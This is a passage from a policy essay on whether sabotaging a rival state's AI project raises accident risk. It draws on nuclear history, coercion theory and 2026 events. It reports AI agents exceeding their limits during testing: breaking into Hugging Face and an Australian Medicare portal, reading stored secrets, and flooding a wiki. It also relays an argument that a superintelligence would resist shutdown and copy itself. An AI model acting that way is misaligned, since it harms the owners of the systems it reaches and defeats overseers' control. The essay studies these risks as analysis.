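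Finally, reviewers inside a secret project can have real power, as Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge shows. In an AI project, they may also see more than outside testers, because they can examine the training data and the weights. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, created a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Its members had access to secret reactor designs but were not responsible for building the reactors. They could only give advice, yet their objections to putting a powerful test reactor near Chicago helped persuade the commission to build it in Idaho instead.

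### Keeping review working under secrecy

Several of Mayak's failures suggest arrangements that a secret AI project could adopt without revealing its weights or its location.

| Failure at Mayak | AI equivalent | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors could not see dose records | Reviewers cannot see training logs or earlier test results | Give cleared reviewers direct access to the records |
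| Nobody measured the waste at the outlet | Nobody monitors how staff and AI agents use the system | Monitor automatically and send copies of the records outside the project |
| Managers hid plutonium to meet targets | Managers hide failed tests | Send results to reviewers and managers at the same time |
| The ban on river water was secret | Other users of the system never hear of a serious fault | Issue warnings that leave out the secret details |

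Reviewers would also need a superior whose career did not depend on the finishing date. If they reported to the head of the project, he could overrule them whenever they threatened the schedule. They could instead report to a separate agency or a legislative committee, and have the power to delay the system's use until someone outside the project had heard their objections. Staff would need a lawful way to take warnings to the same body, because otherwise an engineer would have to break the law to report a serious concern.

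Outside testers could work inside the secure site, or send questions to the model through a monitored connection that returned only its answers. The connection would be enough for many tests of behaviour, but not for studying the model's internal calculations. Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret but go further by having developers publish what their best internal systems can do, along with a safety case (a written argument that the systems are not endangering the public).

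A government could set all of this up much more easily before an attack than after one. Background checks can take months, and a project in a hurry would not want to wait for them. Officials hunting for a saboteur would also be reluctant to let in several hundred strangers, but they might keep reviewers they had already cleared and worked with.

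## When the accident reaches the attacker

An attacker has reason to fear a careless rebuild only if an accident in the victim's project could harm the attacker's own country. Many accidents, such as a failed training run or a data centre fire, would mainly harm the state that was rushing, just as the R-16 explosion killed Soviet engineers and Mayak's waste harmed Soviet villagers. The attacker might welcome such an accident because it would further delay the rival.

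AI can cause harm at a distance more easily than a missile on its launch pad can. An AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) with an internet connection can act on computers in any country.

### How harm could cross a border

| Accident | Who suffers first | What could carry the harm abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Failed training run or ruined chips | The developer | Almost nothing |
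| Faulty system in a hospital or bank | People in that country | Sales of the same system abroad |
| Agents acting outside their limits | Owners of the computers they reach | The internet |
| Theft or escape of model weights | Whoever the new users attack | A copied file |
| Failure of AI that an economy relies on | Domestic firms and workers | Trade and finance |
| Loss of control over a very capable system | Possibly everyone | Networks, copies, and people the system persuades |

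Hendrycks and colleagues worry that model weights could reach terrorists or small pariah states, which might use them to design biological weapons or attack power grids. Even without a leak, people already use AI in attacks. In November 2026 Canada disclosed a breach of its online permit system for exports of controlled goods, including firearms, and suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. The breach affected 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Nobody has linked that attack to a stolen model, but a stronger model would help such attackers. A project rebuilt after sabotage might guard its weights better, which would make a leak less likely.

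Economic harm could spread through trade. If Chinese factories and ports relied on an AI system that failed, American companies would soon run short of parts. *Against racing to AGI* describes a much worse case, in which repeated disruptions weaken several parts of society until the failure of one causes others to fail.

A military accident could reach the attacker fastest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), suggests that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. A state that had just lost its data centres might see itself this way, and its attacker would be an obvious target if the automated system made a mistake.

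A loss of control over superintelligence would be the accident least likely to stay within one country's borders. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a system would resist being switched off, because being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to keep it running. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is, and quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

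### Two intrusions in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers around the world share models and data. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

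OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion on its own systems, stopped it and disclosed it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they were already cancelled. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed that its models had carried out the intrusion.

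Hugging Face is an American company, so that intrusion was mainly a matter between organisations. Another intrusion crossed a national border in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come mostly from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

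| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
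| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government's systems had not detected the agent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email.

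In another case, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks before it spoke publicly. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

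The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions both happened during a leading company's ordinary testing and research, not after sabotage. They are therefore good evidence that such failures can cross borders, but no evidence that an attack makes them more common. They also did far less harm than the accidents that would worry a government considering war.

A project rebuilt after an attack might respond worse to an accident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its agents' past activity. By the time of Kwon's testimony, such reviews were using about 7,000 chips and costing more than $500,000 a day. A project short of chips might not spare that many. OpenAI also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to tell Australia, a close American ally, about the breach, while a secret state project would have little reason to report one to the government that had just attacked it. In November an Australian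 government review recommended mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour (UA.News, *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security*, 2026), but a hostile state could ignore such a rule.

Without a confession, the attacker might mistake an accident for revenge. If a rival's agents entered the attacker's government networks a few months after the attacker had bombed the rival's data centre, officials there would probably assume that someone had sent the agents, and might retaliate for an intrusion nobody had ordered.

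### The attacker's calculation

An attacker can compare its exposure to accidents before and after an attack. Let *c* be the chance that the rival completes the system, *a* the chance of a serious accident if it does, and *h* the harm from that accident that crosses the border. Then

exposure = *c* × *a* × *h*.

Suppose the rival has a 0.8 chance of completing the system and a 0.10 chance of an accident if it does. These numbers, like all the others in this calculation, are only illustrative. With *h* set to 1, exposure is 0.08. An attack cuts the chance of completion to 0.6 but makes the rival more careless. Exposure falls only if

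0.6 × *a* < 0.08, so *a* < 0.13 (approximately).

If the chance of an accident rises by more than a third, the attacker is worse off than before. The table shows how this threshold changes with other factors.

| Effect of the attack | Accident chance must stay below |
|---|---|
| Completion falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Completion falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Completion falls from 0.8 to 0.75 | 0.11 |
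| The rival finishes later but is just as likely to finish | 0.10 |
| Completion falls to 0.6, and accidents do 25 percent more harm abroad | 0.11 |
| Completion falls to 0.6, and the rival isolates its project, halving the harm abroad | 0.27 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic for a rich state that still receives new chips. If an attack only delays such a state, any lasting increase in carelessness raises the attacker's own risk from an accident, unless the delay itself makes the system safer. The last row is a reason for optimism, because the barriers that keep saboteurs out also help contain the project's own agents.

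The formula leaves out accidents that happen before the system is finished. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Suppose accidents during development add 0.02 to exposure before the attack and 0.04 after it, because the rival now tests its systems with less protection. Total exposure before the attack is then 0.10. If the chance of completion falls to 0.6, the finished system's accident chance has to stay below 0.10 for the attacker to benefit, which leaves no room for an increase.

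The formula also leaves out the main reason for attacking in the MAIM argument, fear that a rival will succeed. Suppose the attack doubles the accident chance to 0.20. Exposure to accidents rises from 0.08 to 0.12, but the chance that the rival finishes safely falls from 0.72 to 0.48. An attacker that considered a rival's safe victory more than one-sixth as bad as an accident would still benefit from attacking. A government could therefore order an attack knowing that it would make an accident more likely.

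### When the rival is already reckless

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a rival's recklessness as grounds for sabotage, because a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a rival has a 0.8 chance of completing its project and a 0.5 chance of an accident if it does, so the overall chance of an accident is 0.4. If an attack cuts the chance of completion to 0.4, the overall risk can't rise, even if completion makes an accident certain. The arithmetic gives less support for sabotaging a careful rival, whose accident chance has more room to rise.

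The most careless project may account for most of the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose three projects all finish, with accident chances of 30, 5 and 5 percent. The chance of at least one accident is about 37 percent, but it would be about 10 percent without the first project.

This argument works best if the attack ends the reckless project or delays it for a long time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage could reliably do either, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. They think war would become more likely if AI systems were visibly improving themselves. Burdette and Demelash also consider preventive war unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than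 to stop another state from gaining a monopoly. In that case, the state under attack would already be behind and might see a rushed system as its last chance to catch up.

The threat of sabotage could also encourage caution if states attacked only reckless projects. Developers would then have a reason to test their systems and let others see the results. But if states also attacked careful projects because those were close to success, caution would give no protection.

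### Whether delay makes the rival's system safer

A delayed project may finish when researchers know more about making AI safe. Suppose a year of research cuts the chance of an accident by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08. If the attack delays the rival by a year without making it less likely to finish, haste can raise the accident chance by up to a quarter before the attack stops reducing the attacker's risk. If the attack also cuts the rival's chance of finishing from 0.8 to 0.6, haste can raise the accident chance by up to about two-thirds before that happens.

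A year might not bring that much improvement. *Against racing to AGI* describes an argument, often made by supporters of a race, that alignment research depends on progress in AI. On this view, researchers need capable systems to study because results from weaker ones may not apply to stronger ones, and capable systems may eventually do much of the research. Slowing AI would then slow alignment research too.

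This objection is weaker when sabotage slows only one country, since researchers elsewhere can still study advanced systems. But their discoveries help the victim only if it learns of them and uses them. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it harder for American and Chinese safety researchers to work together. After an attack, the victim might also suspect that safety software from its attacker had been sabotaged too.

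### Could the attacker see safety falling?

The attacker can observe the benefits of its attack more easily than the costs. Satellites can show a ruined data centre but not a cancelled safety test. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that even a rival's progress is hard to follow, because new algorithms and more efficient uses of data can matter as much as chips and data centres, which are easier to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had watched Chinese AI for years.

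Arnold is mainly concerned with seeing a threat that isn't there and missing one that is. An attacker could make both mistakes when judging a project's safety. It might assume that a secretive project is careless, or believe reassuring reports that the project published to avoid another attack.

The attacker would learn very little from a rival's silence about safety. Suppose 90 percent of careless projects stop publishing safety results after sabotage, but so do 70 percent of careful ones, because they fear helping the saboteur. If the attacker initially thought the rival was equally likely to be careless or careful, the silence should raise its estimate that the rival is careless only from 50 to 56 percent.

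Spies could learn more, especially from people inside the project. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, though Chinese companies publish their models, which also gives outsiders information. Sabotage could close both sources if it led the victim to screen its staff more strictly and stop releasing its weights. Spies also may not learn how unsafe the project is, because its own managers may not know. OpenAI's staff saw the alert on 27 June and still misjudged it. Even the independent analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI requested covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

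An attacker could therefore estimate roughly how much it had reduced the rival's chance of finishing, but could do little more than guess how much it had increased the chance of an accident. In the first example, the attack would be worthwhile if the chance of an accident were 0.12 but not if it were 0.15, and no intelligence service could reliably distinguish between the two.

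## Joining a threat to an offer of safety cooperation

An attacker that can't tell how careless its rival has become could try to influence the rival's choice directly. It could threaten to strike again if the rebuilt project skips safety work, and offer help or promise not to attack again if the project keeps testing. Governments have made partly similar offers about nuclear weapons, with mixed results. The difficulty is that the state offering help has just attacked or is threatening to.

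### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that every threat meant to change someone's behaviour contains a promise. A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the intruder stops. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, adds that an unconditional threat may push the target into doing what the threat was meant to prevent.

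In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this promise "coercive assurance." He thinks its absence helps explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers count.

Suppose an attack would cost the target *P*, and complying with the demand would cost it *L*. The chance of an attack is *d* if the target defies the demand and *c* if it complies. Complying makes sense only if

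*L* < (*d* − *c*) × *P*.

If *P* is 100, *L* is 30, *d* is 80 percent and *c* is 20 percent, the right-hand side is 60 and the target complies. The attacker then moves bombers closer and tells its public that the rival is an intolerable danger. That raises *d* to 95 percent, but also *c* to 70 percent, because the bombers are now in place and the public expects action. The right-hand side falls to 25, below *L*, so the target refuses. The steps that made the threat more believable also made it fail, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

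An offer of help worth 10 to the target reduces its loss from complying to 20, so it accepts again. Help can therefore make up for a slightly doubtful promise not to attack. But if the target expects an attack whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to comply, and the help would have to be worth more to it than the whole concession.

Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even after it complies. The attacker may have other demands. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. Another state may attack on its own, as Iran feared Israel would. And a concession may reveal something that invites new threats, which is why Iraq in the 1990s tried to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew.

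To address these fears, he suggests that an attacker tie each punishment to a single demand, restrain its allies, and privately tell the target what the attacker already knows. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, for example, the United States separated its nuclear demands on Iran from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy.

Pauly studies only four of at least 21 cases in which states used threats to enforce nuclear limits, and one episode partly contradicts his argument. In 2003 Iran scaled back its weapons work after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. He replies that the concession was partial, that Iran hid some of the work better, and that it soon looked for assurances. A severe enough threat may therefore win a concession without a convincing promise, but the concession may not last.

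*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, applies the idea to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japanese diplomats offered concessions that autumn, and President Franklin Roosevelt responded with further conditions, including ten new demands on 26 November. Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would end the embargo and chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains that choice, since Japan's government was also fanatical and militaristic.

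### Attacking Iran while talks were under way

The United States and Israel have twice attacked Iran during a period of negotiation. In June 2025 the bombing began in the middle of talks, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion*. The war of February 2026 began one day after talks in Geneva ended without agreement. Those talks were due to resume the following week, according to Reader Supported News' *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not*, which adds that the Iranian officials who would have had to approve a deal died in the first hours of the war.

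The stated aim also changed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy* describes how President Trump spent days signalling that he cared only about Iran's nuclear capabilities, then called on Iranians to overthrow their government, a demand that no nuclear concession could have satisfied.

Diplomacy continued after these attacks. Iran and the United States signed their June 2026 agreement less than four months after the second one began. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says shipping through the Strait of Hormuz recovered to about 60 percent of its pre-war level within two weeks. After the agreement broke down in July, American negotiators kept talking through Qatar and Pakistan while American forces alternated between strikes and pauses (Curlee and Tabatabai, *Fighting While Talking*, 2026).

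Iran has since raised its conditions for negotiating. In October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran FM demands 'credible guarantees' for renewed US talks*, Araghchi demanded guarantees against future attacks because earlier talks had repeatedly ended in bombing. In November he said Iran also wanted proof that Washington was serious (UA.News, *Iran wants guarantees that talks with the US are serious*).

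A government can exaggerate its mistrust to get better terms, and the two sides also disagree about Iran's enriched uranium, so the case doesn't show that the attacks caused the deadlock. It suggests that a state that strikes during talks can still get an agreement later, but has to use some of its bargaining power to prove that the next talks are genuine. A rival would probably be just as suspicious of an offer of AI safety cooperation from such a state, particularly if it involved gathering the rival's best researchers in one place.

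### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials also wanted Soviet weapons to have similar safeguards, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech, hoping that Soviet officials would copy them.

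It was easy to share the idea of a permissive action link (PAL) but harder to share a working design, because a PAL is part of a warhead's electrical system. Its design may reveal how the warhead works or how to defeat the same lock on an American weapon. Fear of revealing this information shaped later decisions.

| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
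| Soviet Union, 1960s | The existence and purpose of the locks | Detailed designs | Soviet engineers built their own, but how much they owed to American hints is unclear |
| China, 1990s | Ways to guard and account for nuclear material | Lock designs, which China had asked for | Exchanges between laboratories ended amid spying allegations |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training, helicopters and detection equipment, worth about $100 million | Lock designs | Pakistan said it had developed its own locks, and outsiders could check little |

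Pakistan was a difficult partner rather than a rival, but its officials still worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. An AI developer would have the same worry about monitoring software from a country that had just sabotaged its training runs.

In the 1970s, American experts found a way to help France, an ally, while revealing less. French scientists described their own warhead work, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. AI evaluators could do something similar by commenting on a rival's test plan without revealing their own model. However, the rival would learn something even from a simple "no", and the method relies on the rival describing its work honestly.

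### Cooperative Threat Reduction

The United States went much further when the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to allow up to $400 million of defence money for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The program, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, supplied armoured blankets for warheads in transit, safer railway wagons, and equipment for cutting up missiles and submarines.

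By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent their Soviet warheads to Russia. Over about two decades, the program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Arms-control treaties and Russia's poverty would have removed some of them anyway, but American money and equipment made the work faster and safer.

Each side still protected its secrets. The United States did not share warhead designs, and Russia kept Americans out of its most sensitive plants. The United States paid for a large plutonium store at Mayak, the site of the 1957 waste explosion, but the two governments never agreed on how Americans could confirm that the plutonium inside came from dismantled weapons.

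Critics in Congress objected that American money freed Russian money for new weapons. Congress therefore made the aid conditional on the president certifying that recipients were committed to limits such as not modernising their militaries beyond their legitimate defence needs. The same objection would apply if an attacker lent chips to a rival to monitor the rival's AI agents. A rival that had already planned to do this monitoring with its own chips could use them to build a stronger system instead.

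Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint nuclear security work the following year, after it seized Crimea. The seizure broke a promise to respect Ukraine's borders that Russia had made in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up its warheads. The seizure and Libya's fate give any state considering a similar bargain a reason to ask whether it will still hold in 20 years.

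Cooperative Threat Reduction is an imperfect model for offering safety help to a sabotaged AI project. Its recipients were short of money and no longer regarded the United States as an immediate enemy. A rich state that had just lost its data centres would be angrier and need the help less.

### What the AI proposals offer

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to back MAIM's threats with continuous talks, agreed escalation steps and verification. For verification, states could check where chips are or use AI to help inspect data centres. They think wary rivals would accept limits only if someone could detect and stop violations, so the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to build the inspection system.

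Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness about what would trigger sabotage. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. But a state can avoid crossing a vague limit by not attacking the grid at all. An AI developer told to stop needs to know what counts as stopping, or it can't be sure that compliance will protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly address this by naming fully automated AI research as the most important activity to deter.

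Pauly's reasons for mistrust apply here too. If China accepted limits on AI research, it might still face chip controls and a dispute over Taiwan. A deal between China and the United States would not bind Russia, which Hendrycks and Khoja think might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders. A possible attacker would also learn from inspections where the surviving chips were. The argument for MAIM depends on states being unable to trust a rival's promise not to misuse superintelligence, so it is hard to see why they would trust its promise not to sabotage them.

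In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, proposes formal promises not to attack. He would have the United States adopt the promise as official doctrine, let others see some of its activities, and work with China on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. With this promise, a state would tell its rival that it means no harm, unlike in coercive assurance, where it promises to spare the rival only if the rival complies.

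He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work, so his plan also includes better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it calls for resilience, meaning dispersed and protected data centres and a society that can function through an AI disaster. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and do not try to slow AI development.

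Resilience could make hasty rebuilding less likely, because a developer whose safety records, test systems and weights survive an attack has less lost time to recover. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals may see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when attacking seems urgent. He concedes that this could change if a clear threshold appeared, so his plan is most convincing when states have the least reason to attack.

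*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation on safety would advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared safety procedures may be suitable. A procedure for reporting incidents reveals little about a model, while a joint test of the model's hacking ability reveals much more and can show a developer what to improve.

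Some safety methods also make AI more useful. Training models on human judgements of their answers began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into popular products. A state that shared such a method might make its rival's system safer and more powerful.

### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China described the same arrangements but referred to AI rather than "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

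Each government first has to learn about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. A channel for sharing this information could reduce the danger that a state mistakes an accident for revenge. Triolo thinks it could remain useful when tensions are high, if both sides can protect sensitive information.

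On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). That would be closer to safety assistance than an alert channel. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

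China's summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. It adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days earlier. The two governments can evidently discuss AI safety while competing over chips. Nobody knows whether the dialogue would survive sabotage, and neither government has publicly linked the dialogue to a threat of sabotage.

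### What to offer before, during and after an attack

**Before an attack**, cooperation is easiest and rivals have the least reason to suspect a trick. They could publish testing procedures, agree on what an incident report should contain, and encourage each other to keep copies of safety records at distant sites. A project that later lost its data centres could then resume testing without redesigning every check. Publishing also avoids some of the mistrust that Pakistan felt, because a recipient can inspect and adapt a written procedure or open code more easily than a sealed device.

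The threatening state would also have to define compliance narrowly. It might promise to leave a project alone as long as humans direct its research and inspectors can confirm it. If the state later demanded an end to the whole project, it would repeat Roosevelt's mistake.

During an attack, the most useful thing the attacker could offer is a clear way to end it. The attacker could say what it will hit next, what would make it stop, and how long the target has to decide. It could also spare the systems that the developer uses for monitoring and safety testing, although these often share buildings and chips with the developer's other systems.

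If the attack was covert, the attacker could reveal which files it had corrupted. Without this information, the victim might deploy a damaged system or discard months of sound work. But the disclosure would expose the attacker's methods and help its rival recover, and the victim would not know whether the list was complete. So even an honest list would help mainly if the victim could check it.

After an attack, the victim will probably need time most, and the attacker could offer some by slowing its own project. The offer has to be conditional, as the earlier example of a four-month setback shows. In that example, the victim could improve its chance of winning by skipping three months of testing. Suppose the rival now waits three months.

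| What the rival does | Victim's chance with testing | Victim's chance without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Does not wait | 40% | 70% |
| Waits three months whatever the victim does | 70% | 100% |
| Waits three months only if the victim tests | 70% | 70% |

If the attacker waits unconditionally, the victim benefits but can still gain 30 percentage points by skipping tests. If the attacker waits only on condition that the victim tests, that gain disappears, and a wait of more than three months makes testing the better choice. For this to work, the attacker would have to know whether the tests were genuine, and the victim would have to know that the attacker had stopped. Each would need inspectors inside the other's project at the time when both had most reason to fear spies.

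The attacker's government would also find such an offer hard to defend at home, since it would be giving back part of the delay it had risked a war to gain. And if only reckless projects received these offers, developers would learn that neglecting safety is rewarded. A careful project that a rival had attacked would have reason to resent getting nothing or to become less careful. The attacker could reduce this problem by offering the same terms to every project that accepts inspection, including those it has never threatened.
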